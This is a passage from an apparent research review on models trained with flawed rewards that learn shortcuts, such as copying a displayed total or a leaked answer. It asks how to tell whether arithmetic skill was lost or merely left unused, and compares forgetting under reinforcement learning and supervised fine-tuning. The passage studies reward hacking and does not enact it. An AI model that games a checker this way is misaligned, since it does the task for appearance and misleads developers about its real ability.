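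In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. They tried another 500 numbers, each the product of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. On a test made up only of primes, a model that always answers "prime" gets 100% and one that always answers "composite" gets 0%, although neither can tell primes from composites. Both would get 50% on an even mix.

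The March responses looked like worked solutions, but most of them listed the possible divisors and then stated that none divided the number, without doing the divisions. GPT-4 doesn't seem to have been testing for primes in March either, so the fall in accuracy is no evidence that it had lost the ability by June. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect fine-tuning in general to leave a model's capabilities largely unchanged, because the model acquires them in pretraining, but their experiment doesn't test that wider claim.

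An arithmetic test has the same flaw for a copying model if the displayed totals are all wrong or all right.

### Changing the prompt

The simplest test is to remove the shortcut, which for the copying model means giving it the same sums without the displayed total. If accuracy returned to about 0.64, the model could clearly still add. If accuracy stayed near zero, copying the displayed number could no longer explain the failure, but the model might still be failing because of a habit of printing only an answer line. The hint-trained model's failure without its hint doesn't rule out this explanation.

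Researchers can then return to a prompt format in which the model used to do well. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that adding the official chat template, the fixed text that marks off a user's message, substantially lowered the accuracy of two pretrained Qwen2.5 models on a maths benchmark. When they trained one of these models with the template, much of its apparent improvement was a return to the score it had without the template before training. If training has made a template unfamiliar or tied it to the shortcut, that template could hide a skill in the same way.

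Worked examples raised the untrained Qwen model's accuracy in the early runs and may help a trained model too. If they restore its accuracy, the failure came from how the model responded by default. The examples might also teach the model something, so the starting model should get the same ones for comparison. The examples must not demonstrate the shortcut, as one in the copying run's prompt did.

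If the model still prints only an answer, researchers can write the beginning of its response. For 25 − 12 + 6, they might supply "25 − 12 = 13, 13 + 6 =" and see whether the model continues with 19. This skips the point at which it would have copied. A correct continuation shows only that the model can do one addition, so researchers can then supply less and less of the working. A model that needs only "25 − 12 =" to finish correctly has an unused skill. A model that completes each step set up for it but goes wrong when left to continue may have lost the ability to carry a calculation through.

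A recovered score could still come from a new shortcut. Wang and colleagues' method for detecting hidden shortcuts would help here. They cut a response's working short at various points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how often the answer earned the reward. The hint-trained model earned the reward after only a small part of its working, while a model trained without the hint needed nearly all of it. If a retested model gets long sums right only with most of its working in place, it is probably using the working to calculate.

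### Sampling many answers

One response per sum will usually miss a skill that the model uses in one response out of twenty. Drawing more responses makes it visible. If each response is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts (p = 0.05), the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds (pass@64) is 0.96, so a model that rarely uses its skill scores almost as well as one that always does. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k this way to find which problems a model can solve at all, rather than which it usually solves.

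But guessing also succeeds eventually. The table compares two models that only guess with one that calculates correctly in 5% of its responses and is wrong in the rest.

| k | Correct calculation 5% of the time | Guessing among 10 answers | Guessing among 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.008 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.06 |

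A model that guesses among ten answers scores higher at every k than a model that has the skill but uses it only 5% of the time. Keeping k between 2 and 32, as *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends, therefore doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting only the problems on which at least a set share of responses is correct. A threshold of 20% would filter out the guessing, but it would also filter out the rarely used skill.

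Sums with many possible answers help much more, as the last column shows, and so does checking the working. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) describes a version of pass@k that counts a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. Another language model checks each response several times. For plain sums, a program can check every step.

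Rare successes can come from sound reasoning rather than guessing. Yue and colleagues read the working for grade-school word problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its responses. The original model produced at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the model trained with reinforcement learning did so for 23 of 25.

The most useful measure of whether a copying model can still add is its accuracy on the responses in which it calculates. This estimates c, the accuracy of honest calculation, even if the model rarely calculates. If 5% of responses contain a calculation, 256 responses to a sum provide about 13 to score. The starting model should be tested on the same sums, because the trained model may calculate only on the easy ones.

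It also matters how the successes are spread. A model with p = 0.05 on every sum has a pass@64 of 0.96. If p is 0.10 on half the sums and zero on the rest, average accuracy is the same but pass@64 is only 0.50. The second pattern would suggest that the model can still do some kinds of sum and not others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve, from k = 1 to k = 256, for a related reason: pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. The usual estimate draws n responses to a problem, counts the m correct ones, and works out what share of all possible sets of k responses contains no correct one:

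pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The result is then averaged over the problems.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI-Math*, instead showed a model two of its own sampled solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. They asked it for a new solution without telling it which was correct. Of 621 attempts, 272 (43.8%) were correct. This is weak evidence of hidden skill, because a model that picked one of the two answers at random would be right half the time. Ordinary sampling had also shown that the model could solve each of these problems.

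The Stanford calculator experiment applied only the first of these tests, removing the tool and drawing several responses per puzzle.

### Reading the answer correctly

All these scores also depend on the extraction rule. The experimenter behind the format-only run compared three extraction rules on 500 responses, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the independent judge. On a separate set of 50 responses, the judge had agreed with the experimenter's labels 48 times, and the labels were wrong in the other two cases.

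The audit scored each rule on precision P, the share of the responses it accepted that were really correct, and recall R, the share of correct responses that it accepted. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy according to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last number must be right | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 26.6% |
| The right number may appear anywhere | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 38.4% |
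| The number inside the answer tags must be right | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 9.2% |

The judge marked 28.0% of the responses correct. The same responses could therefore count as 9% or 38% correct, with no change in the model.

Training can also change how well a rule works. For example, the tag rule would miss far fewer right answers after format-only training. An audit therefore needs to cover responses from both the starting model and the trained one.

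With many samples, even a small share of wrongly accepted responses can produce a high score. The last-number rule accepted 5 of the 360 wrong responses, or 1.4%. If every wrong response had that chance of being accepted, a model that never got a sum right would have a pass@64 of 0.59. The rule that accepts the right number anywhere accepted 57 of the 360, and at that rate pass@64 would be almost 1. These pass@64 estimates are probably too high, because such errors tend to cluster on particular problems, but they show why each apparent success in a large sample needs checking.

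### Scoring worked solutions

Sampling won't help if the model almost never starts a calculation. Researchers can instead give the model a correct worked solution and measure the probability it assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The model doesn't have to produce any of the solution itself.

Suppose a collapsed model starts to calculate in one response out of a million, but then gets each of the seven steps in an eight-number sum right with probability 0.95. The whole solution has a probability of about 0.7 in a million, which is too low to find by sampling in practice. Nearly all of that improbability comes from the opening tokens. If training had also damaged the arithmetic, the probabilities would have dropped at the tokens that give each step's result too. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the probability of the whole solution, so they need to compare the probability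 of each token with the starting model's.

Yue and colleagues used a similar method to compare models. They measured the probability that the original models assigned to solutions from models trained with reinforcement learning, and concluded that the original models could already produce those solutions. To test a collapsed model, one would do the reverse and measure the probability it assigns to the original model's correct solutions. Solutions from elsewhere might get a low probability just because their style is unfamiliar.

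It also helps to compare the probability the model gives the right number with the probabilities it gives plausible wrong ones. Zhou (2026) does this for invented facts in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, comparing the right answer with seven others that would fit the question. After "25 − 12 =", the candidates could be 13, 12, 14 and 37. If 13 still led by as wide a margin as in the starting model, the model would still favour the right result over the wrong ones, even if it now gave most of its probability to something other than a number.

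Palit and colleagues found such a ranking in the simplified network they used to study forgotten facts. New answers had displaced the old ones, but even when recall was at its lowest, the network still ranked the correct answer for most old facts first among the answers that the new facts did not use.

If a model assigns high probabilities to the steps of a correct solution it is shown, that is weaker evidence that it can still do arithmetic than a correct sum it writes unaided. The model predicts each step from correct earlier steps, even where it would have made a mistake itself. The solutions should also include long sums of random numbers, which the model is unlikely to have memorised.

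### Probing the activations

Probes can also find a right answer that the model doesn't write, as they did in Qwen3-4B. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. They chose 800 sums so that the model got about half wrong. The probes had to predict the first digit of the correct answer, where most errors occurred. In the last layers, the best probes were right more than 90% of the time, which they could not have achieved by only reading off the digit the model was about to write.

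A probe might do the addition itself, because the activations also contain the two numbers. Sun and colleagues checked this by training probes on an early layer. Those probes could read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes could not reliably predict the sum until much deeper in the network. This suggests that the model, not the probe, did most of the addition. However, the deeper layers may hold the two numbers in a form that is easier for a probe to add. Sun and colleagues think the probes probably refine partial and noisy information about the result rather than read off a finished answer.

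A successful probe on a collapsed model would show that training had not removed all information about the result. The model might still be unable to use that information, and Dalton's mostly unsuccessful attempts to switch carries on and off give some reason to doubt that it could. Sun and colleagues also used probes to find steps in word problems that were probably wrong, then had the model redo them, which corrected at most 11% of the wrong steps.

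A probe that fails to find the answer in a model's activations also doesn't show whether the skill is lost. A model that copies the displayed number doesn't need to work out the sum, so the answer may be absent even if the model could still calculate it. Researchers should probe the model while it continues a calculation they have begun, and train the same kind of probe on the model from before reinforcement learning for comparison.

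### Retraining and savings

When no prompt or sampling method brings the skill back, researchers can retrain a copy of the model on honest sums and measure its savings against a model that never had the skill:

savings = 1 − (updates needed to relearn) / (updates needed to learn for the first time)

If the collapsed model reaches a chosen accuracy in 20 updates and the comparison model takes 100, the savings are 80%.

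*Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a measurement of this kind in speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another. The researchers retrained them on the first language and tested them every 100 steps to see whether they reached a set accuracy sooner than models without the early exposure. They then swapped layers between the two kinds of model and repeated the retraining to find where the advantage lay. Swapping layers between a collapsed model and a comparison model could help locate what remains of the arithmetic.

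Zhou's experiment shows how many controls the comparison needs. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented facts and then on about 3,000 new ones, which weakened its recall of the first set. The model had learned the right answers to some of the original questions and wrong answers to others. For a third group, it had seen the same names and possible answers but never how they matched. Across the runs, each fact appeared in all three groups. Zhou then retrained the model on one fact at a time.

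In the main comparison, the log odds of the right answer rose by 0.177 more for facts the model had once learned than for those whose answers it had never seen. This is an average over tests after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, and it means the odds grew by a factor about 19% larger. The facts with wrong answers showed no such advantage, so it probably didn't come from practice at answering the question. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning completely new facts.

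The forgetting in this experiment was only partial, and the learned facts had a head start when retraining began. Their advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this. A harsher procedure nearly removed the head start by reducing every group to chance, while badly damaging the model's predictions of ordinary text. Zhou excluded it because savings measured in a broken model would be meaningless. A model whose arithmetic has collapsed should likewise pass a check on ordinary text before its savings are measured.

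Comparing the model with a first-time learner is even more important when testing for lost arithmetic than when testing for lost facts. Zheng and colleagues could retrain a model on half of the old facts and test it on the other half, because learning one invented person's birthplace doesn't help a model work out another's. But practice on some sums can teach a model to add in general, so success on unpractised sums doesn't show that the old skill survived. Since a pretrained model that has never seen arithmetic is hard to find, one substitute is to teach the collapsed model an invented operation of similar difficulty and see whether it relearns addition faster than it learns the new operation, although similar difficulty is hard to guarantee.

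With enough help, retraining can take a model beyond its original level. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that gives a model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the limit of its ability, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it learned. The method raised pass@256 above the original models' scores. Retraining with worked solutions could likewise teach a collapsed model new arithmetic, so the first few updates are the most informative about whether the skill was lost or unused. In Zhou's experiment, the gap in the probability of the right answer was widest after about two updates and had nearly closed by the sixteenth.

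Retraining can also damage other skills. Cui, Yang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on three maths problems in turn, then retrained it on the first, which it had partly forgotten. Correct responses to that problem rose from 11 to 16 out of 16, but correct responses to four related problems that the model had mastered fell from 64 to 23 out of 64. After 25 steps, the score on the related problems had already fallen to 22, and the score on the retrained problem had not yet improved.

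If researchers retrained a collapsed model on addition and then found that it could not subtract, the retraining might have caused the failure. They should finish the other tests before retraining and use a fresh copy of the collapsed model for each round.

### Comparison models and fresh sums

The most important comparison is with the starting model, tested with the same prompts, sampling settings and extraction rule. A model trained for just as long, but with a reward that has no shortcut, shows what the same amount of training would have done otherwise. As in the experiment with leaked answers, though, it can't show what the model could do before training.

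A third comparison is to train the model equally long with a random reward, unrelated to the answer. If accuracy falls as far as it does with the shortcut reward, the updates themselves may be causing the damage, for example because they are too large. If accuracy falls only with the shortcut reward, that reward is the more likely cause.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with honest, random and inverted rewards on arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Performance improved steadily with the honest reward. With the random reward, which was given half the time whatever the answer, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. With the inverted reward, which was higher for worse answers, performance quickly collapsed. They describe this as an erosion of the model's mathematical ability, but a model that could still do the arithmetic could also get the inverted reward by writing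 any wrong number. They did not retest the collapsed model in a way that would show whether it had lost the ability or stopped using it.

Their measure was also more lenient than accuracy. Many of the answers were long decimals, so they gave partial credit for coming close. With a as the model's answer, b as the correct one and ε as a small constant that prevents division by zero, the reward was

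r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 90 earns 0.45. A model can therefore earn a good part of the reward by rough estimation, so tests for a lost skill should measure exact accuracy as well as reward.

The problems came from RandomCalculation, which Wu and colleagues generated to avoid test questions that models had memorised. When they gave the same model the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a popular benchmark, it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, but it completed none on a newer benchmark. A drop in its MATH-500 score could therefore mean that the model had stopped recalling answers, even if it still calculated as well as before.

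RandomCalculation builds random expressions from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. The model is very unlikely to have seen any of these expressions, and their answers are hard to guess. Most would be too hard for the small model in the copying run, so testing it would require freshly generated problems that are easy enough for the model to solve before the run.

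Researchers should also repeat each kind of training with several random seeds, because otherwise they can easily mistake ordinary variation between runs for the effect of a shortcut. Zhou set a limit in advance on how much two models' answers could differ and still count as equivalent. Models with the same training history but different seeds differed by more than that limit.

### What the results can establish

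The table assumes fresh sums, an audited extraction rule and the same tests on the starting model.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Accuracy returns to its starting level without the shortcut, or with worked examples | The skill was unused |
| The model rarely calculates, but is as accurate as the starting model on the same sums when it does | The skill is unused |
| pass@64 is high, but few of the right answers have correct working | None, because guessing could explain the score |
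| Calculations rarely start, but the model gives correct steps their old probability once one is under way | The steps are intact, and the model has mainly stopped choosing to calculate |
| Correct steps have become less likely, and accuracy stays lower with every prompt | Training has probably damaged the skill, and retraining can show how much remains |
| A probe finds the right answer, but no prompt or sampling method does | Some information about the answer survives, but the model may be unable to use it |
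| The other tests fail, but the model relearns much faster than a first-time learner | Part of the skill survived, so it was not completely lost |
| The other tests fail, and the model relearns no faster than a first-time learner | The skill is lost, as far as these tests can show |
| Accuracy falls just as far after training with a random reward | The fall may not be due to the shortcut, whether the skill is lost or unused |

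## How reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in what they forget

When researchers teach a model a new task, reinforcement learning usually damages its other skills much less than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates solutions prepared in advance. This gives some reason to expect a model's arithmetic to survive training on a shortcut. But the reinforcement learning in these comparisons rewarded correct answers, and some of the reasons for the difference may not apply when the reward is for a shortcut.

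### Less forgetting for the same gain

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded only success and used no KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning on maths and chemistry, they used correct solutions from larger models. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

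They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. These scores hardly changed as models trained with reinforcement learning improved at their new task, but fell under supervised fine-tuning. The fall was sharpest in the maths experiment, where even a small improvement at the new task came with a large drop in the benchmark scores.

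None of the six benchmarks specifically tests arithmetic. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Retaining by Doing*, because one of the tasks they trained models on was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Their supervised models learned to imitate correct solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives, in percentage points, the gain on Countdown and the average drop on the other tasks, which included a maths benchmark.

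| Model | Method | Gain on Countdown | Drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GRPO | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The negative drops are slight improvements. With GRPO, both models learned more and forgot nothing measurable on average.

In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast when they taught vision models to reassemble shuffled pictures. With GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter model went from solving none of the puzzles to 66%, and its score for locating described objects in photographs fell only from 88.8% to 88.4%. A copy trained to imitate bare answers solved 53% of the puzzles, but its score for locating objects fell to 6.1%. A third copy, trained to imitate correct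 solutions that the model had produced during reinforcement learning, solved 70% and scored 84.6% on locating objects. Much of the protection therefore came from the training data rather than the algorithm.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares how reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning affect the attention heads that support a model's earlier skills. Supervised fine-tuning disrupted these heads more, although it taught the new task faster.

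### Why sampling from the current model favours small changes

Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model trains on responses it has just produced. The model may be very unlikely to write a solution that comes from another source, and learning to imitate that solution can change the model much more than training on its own responses does.

Shenfeld and colleagues make this precise for a reward of 1 or 0. Let S be the set of responses the checker accepts, and π₀(S) the probability that the original model produces one of them. For any policy q that always earns the reward,

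KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₀ restricted to S) − log π₀(S)

The last term is the same for every such policy. The first term is zero only if q keeps the accepted responses in their original proportions and drops the rest. Of the policies that always earn the reward, this one is therefore the closest to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest fully rewarded policy that the network can represent. They acknowledge that real networks don't generally meet those conditions.

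Their experiments also suggest that on-policy data reduces forgetting. On the chemistry questions, a simplified method that reinforced the model's own correct responses without penalising wrong ones caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that penalised wrong responses but used only examples from other sources caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues likewise found that removing the KL penalty or the advantage calculation usually made little difference to forgetting.

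One of their results does not fit the argument about closeness well. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B to answer general-knowledge questions using correct solutions sampled once from the original model, it lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks. By the equation above, those solutions come from the closest fully rewarded policy, so imitating them should cause little forgetting. Drawing fresh solutions at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented such losses in the Qwen models they tested. The source of the solutions is evidently not the only factor, and how hard and how often the model trains on the same texts may also matter.

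Chen and colleagues use a simulation to offer a complementary explanation. They represent a model's responses as a curve with one hump for old skills and another for the new task. Supervised fine-tuning heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to the target responses, so it can pull probability away from the old hump to cover them. Reinforcement learning can move the new hump towards the target and leave the old one nearly unchanged. When the two methods had made the same gain on the new task, the old hump's overlap with its ideal shape had fallen by 0.12 under supervised fine-tuning and barely changed under reinforcement learning.

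This protection depends on where the model starts. With only one hump, the reinforcement learning objective did slightly worse, losing 0.70 of the overlap compared with 0.64. With two humps, it also began to cause forgetting when Chen and colleagues moved the target further away. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the disturbance to the old hump is exponentially small if the two humps are well separated, but the proof assumes that the training target explicitly includes the old behaviour.

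### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. They took a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. When the network was shown an even digit during this training, any even digit counted as a correct answer.

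The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, averaged over the original model's responses:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) · log [ π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ]

A curve fitted to this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). R² was 0.93 for the version averaged over the trained model's responses, KL(π ‖ π₀), and only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. The fit was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

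The researchers also worked out which digit labels would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This supports the idea that forgetting depends more on how much the network's behaviour changes than on the training method.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks. For example, when Qwen2.5 1.5B was trained on general-knowledge questions using its own solutions, it diverged by 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When it was trained on the larger model's solutions, it diverged by 9.2 but lost 11.9 points.

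The role of on-policy data is also in dispute. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studies distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. At equal learning rates, training on the model's own responses led to slightly more forgetting in nearly every comparison. The learning rate mattered more. In the paper's KL(π₀ ‖ π)-style set-up, where the teacher's probabilities supply the weights, lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting without much loss on the new task. Distillation has no reward, so these results don't overturn the comparisons with GRPO, but they show that on-policy data alone doesn't guarantee protection against forgetting.

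A more basic limitation is that divergence on a new task does not directly measure how the model has changed on the old one. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting based on the divergence on the old task's responses. The usual GRPO penalty covers only prompts from the current task, so a model could stay close to the original on those prompts and still drift on others.

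### Does the protection extend to shortcuts?

None of these studies rewarded a shortcut, so we can only infer how their findings apply when training does. Whether the model loses its arithmetic seems to depend on whether it can earn the full reward by calculating.

Early in the three-strategy model's run, 48% of rollouts are correct calculations and another 5% take the shortcut, so the checker accepts 53%. If the model could learn to calculate without errors, the fully rewarded policy closest to the original would keep the same ratio of correct calculations to shortcuts, with 91% calculations and 9% shortcuts. Its divergence from the original, KL(π ‖ π₀), would be −log 0.53, or about 0.6, compared with about 3.0 for a policy that always takes the shortcut.

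In this case, a preference for nearby policies would protect calculation. But if the model can't get beyond 80% accuracy by calculating, any policy that still calculates loses some reward. The only fully rewarded policy the model can represent is then the one that always takes the shortcut, so a preference for the closest solution makes no difference, however far away that policy is.

In the copying run, always copying was far from the untrained model's usual behaviour. It was much closer for Moya and colleagues' model, which had already learned to copy. Correctness collapsed in both experiments. A shortcut close to the model's original behaviour may spare other skills, but it also more easily displaces the skill being trained.

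The direction of the KL divergence also matters here. Suppose the original model, π₀, copied 5% of the time and calculated otherwise. As the copying rate of the trained model, π, rises from 99% to 99.99%, KL(π ‖ π₀) rises only from 2.9 to 3.0, because the original model already copied sometimes. KL(π₀ ‖ π), the better predictor of forgetting, rises from 4.2 to 8.6, because the trained model now almost never calculates. By that measure, a complete collapse into the shortcut is a large change even if the original model used it fairly often.

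Finally, the studies mostly measured skills unlike the new task. Ordinary sums closely resemble sums with a displayed total, so training on displayed totals could easily change how the model answers both. Zhang and colleagues' supervised models forgot most on tasks whose answers were formatted like the puzzle answers. Wang and colleagues' model likewise failed on problems without the leaked answers.

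### How a model changes its own training data

Average scores can hide forgetting within a single domain. Shen and colleagues therefore tracked accuracy problem by problem at a series of checkpoints. The attained gain is the average rise from a problem's starting accuracy to its best so far. The unrecovered loss is the average fall from that best to its current accuracy. Together they give

change in accuracy = attained gain − unrecovered loss

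Suppose accuracy on one problem rises from 20% to 90%, while accuracy on another rises from 60% to 70% and then falls to 10%. Averaged over the two problems, the attained gain is 40 points and the unrecovered loss is 30. Average accuracy rises by 10 points, so looking only at the average would miss the collapse on the second problem.

Such losses can occur even on a fixed set of problems. Problems that the model always solves or always fails contribute nothing to the updates, so as the model changes, training keeps shifting to the problems it currently solves only some of the time.

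To find out whether this shifting sequence causes forgetting, Shen and colleagues saved the successful rollouts from GRPO runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning. One copy of the starting model saw them in their original order and another saw the same rollouts shuffled. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on coding, where accuracy started at 23.8%:

| Order | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Final pass@1 | Final pass@64 |
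|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8 | 12.4 | 53.2% | 71.2% |
| Shuffled | 37.5 | 4.3 | 57.0% | 77.6% |

The copy trained in the original order learned more at its peak but lost three times as much as the other copy. Unrecovered loss was higher with the original order in all six combinations of model and domain, although the gap was often smaller than in this case. Final pass@1 was lower with the original order in only four of the six. Since both copies were trained on identical rollouts, the order must have caused the difference.

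This is consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning preserves unrelated skills. A model can keep its general knowledge while losing the ability to solve particular problems in the domain it is practising, and arithmetic trained with a shortcut reward is part of that domain.

### What replay preserves

Shuffling isn't possible during a live run because the later rollouts don't exist yet, so Shen and colleagues used replay. They stored successful rollouts and, at each step, added a small supervised term that made some of them more likely. They favoured problems the model had recently done badly on.

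Compared with ordinary GRPO, replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings and raised pass@64 in all eight. The largest reduction came with Qwen3-8B-Base on maths, where unrecovered loss fell from 17.5 to 4.5 points and final pass@1 rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. Even with replay, pass@64 ended at 75.5%, slightly below the original model's 77.3%. Replay was more reliable than a KL penalty, which restricts learning and protects only what the original model could already do.

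The eighth setting is the closest to arithmetic. Each puzzle replaces the digits of an addition with letters, and the model must work out which digit each letter stands for. Qwen2.5-3B began with a pass@1 of 0.4%. With ordinary training, it largely stopped improving within 150 steps and ended at 31.8%, while training with replay brought it to 58.6%.

The ordinary run stalled because rollouts of the same puzzle no longer differed in reward. If the model solves a puzzle in 0.4% of its attempts, 94% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no success. At a success rate of 0.01%, the figure is 99.8%, so the reward can hardly ever restore the solution. The model's final pass@64 was 31.8%, the same as its pass@1, so it solved each puzzle either nearly every time or not at all.

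Unrecovered loss was only 0.2 points in the ordinary run, but the measure is misleading here. If the model once solved a puzzle in one attempt out of 250 and then loses that ability, the average barely changes. Those rare successes may still have been the only ones that training could have built on.

A model that always copies has the same difficulty. Every copy gets a reward of 1 from the faulty checker and 0 from a corrected one, so the advantages are zero in both cases. Neither checker helps the model return to calculation, even if its weights still support it. Replaying old successes could help, but only if some were correct calculations. Because the faulty checker also accepts copies, a store of "successful" rollouts would gradually fill with them.

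Shen and colleagues also compared each reward with the average of past rewards for the same problem, which lets a group of failures have negative advantages. If someone corrected the checker after a collapse, this method might discourage copying, because copies would earn less than before, but it wouldn't directly reinforce calculation. In their coding experiment, the method preserved fewer solutions than replay did.

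### Repeated solutions and fragile skills

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, studied how well a skill withstands later training on something else. Several versions of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model learned a variant of Countdown, then received twenty updates each, at a high learning rate, on unrelated puzzles with bare answers. Sheikh started each test response with the marker that opens the model's reasoning, so that a model would not automatically fail just because it no longer started reasoning on its own.

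| Countdown training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond learning the format | 54.9% | 45.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 62.2% | 59.4% |
| Imitating 6,400 samples from the reinforcement learning model, about once each | 57.0% | 57.6% |
| Imitating 579 successful solutions from a reinforcement learning run, about eight times each | 61.2% | 2.6% |

The model trained repeatedly on the same 579 solutions lost nearly all its accuracy, although it had looked as good as the others beforehand. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept most of its accuracy, but so did the supervised model trained on each sample about once. This suggests that repetition, rather than supervised fine-tuning itself, made the first model fragile.

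The two supervised models also differed in how many examples they were trained on, so Sheikh separated these factors in experiments on maths. One model was trained repeatedly on 579 solutions, and its score fell from 95.4% to 22.5% after the same kind of unrelated training. Another was trained on the same problems equally often, but with a new correct solution each time, and its score went from 94.6% to 94.2%. The effect recurred in further runs, though its size varied almost fivefold under one of the other kinds of later training.

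This may help explain why training on solutions sampled once from the original model did so much damage in Chen and colleagues' experiments. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new solutions each time it returns to a problem, whereas their supervised models were trained twice on a fixed set. But Sheikh saw little fragility after one to three training passes on maths, so the high learning rate in Chen and colleagues' smaller models may be a better explanation.

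Most of the lost maths was still in the model but unused. After a different round of unrelated training, on everyday instructions, five updates on correct reasoning closed 98% of the gap between the damaged model and the one that had seen each solution once. Twenty updates on reasoning that contained almost no maths worked equally well. Sheikh did not repeat this test on Countdown, where similarly damaged models kept searching without finding an answer and about nine in ten responses reached the 16,384-token limit.

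KL divergence was a poor predictor of which models would break. Sheikh trained one maths model to favour its most likely responses without repeating any text. Its behaviour moved about three quarters as far from the original as the repeatedly trained model's did, but it was robust. Another model lost 27 points on Countdown even though Sheikh had kept it very close to the original during repeated training.

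What this implies for a copying model is unclear. Its responses are nearly identical across rollouts, so it loses the variety that reinforcement learning normally provides. But the behaviour it repeats is the shortcut, so later training might disrupt the copying rather than the arithmetic. Researchers could test this by briefly training a collapsed model on something unrelated, then giving it sums without a displayed total.

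## Training methods that preserve the skill

Reinforcement learning usually leaves a model's unrelated skills intact, but when it rewards a shortcut on a task, the model's accuracy on that task can collapse. To prevent this, developers can change the reward, limit how training changes the model, confine the unwanted changes to weights they later delete, or include problems that the model can solve only by doing the calculation.

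A training method can prevent the shortcut without preserving the model's arithmetic, or the reverse, so a low shortcut rate doesn't show that the model can still do arithmetic. A better test uses problems where the shortcut is unavailable.

### Changing the reward

A developer who knows what is wrong with the checker can fix it. The small Qwen model improved at sums when its checker accepted only right answers, and rewarding accuracy as well as format prevented the collapse seen with the format-only reward. If the prompt leaks the right answer, the developer has to remove the leak, because a better checker would still accept the correct answers the model copies.

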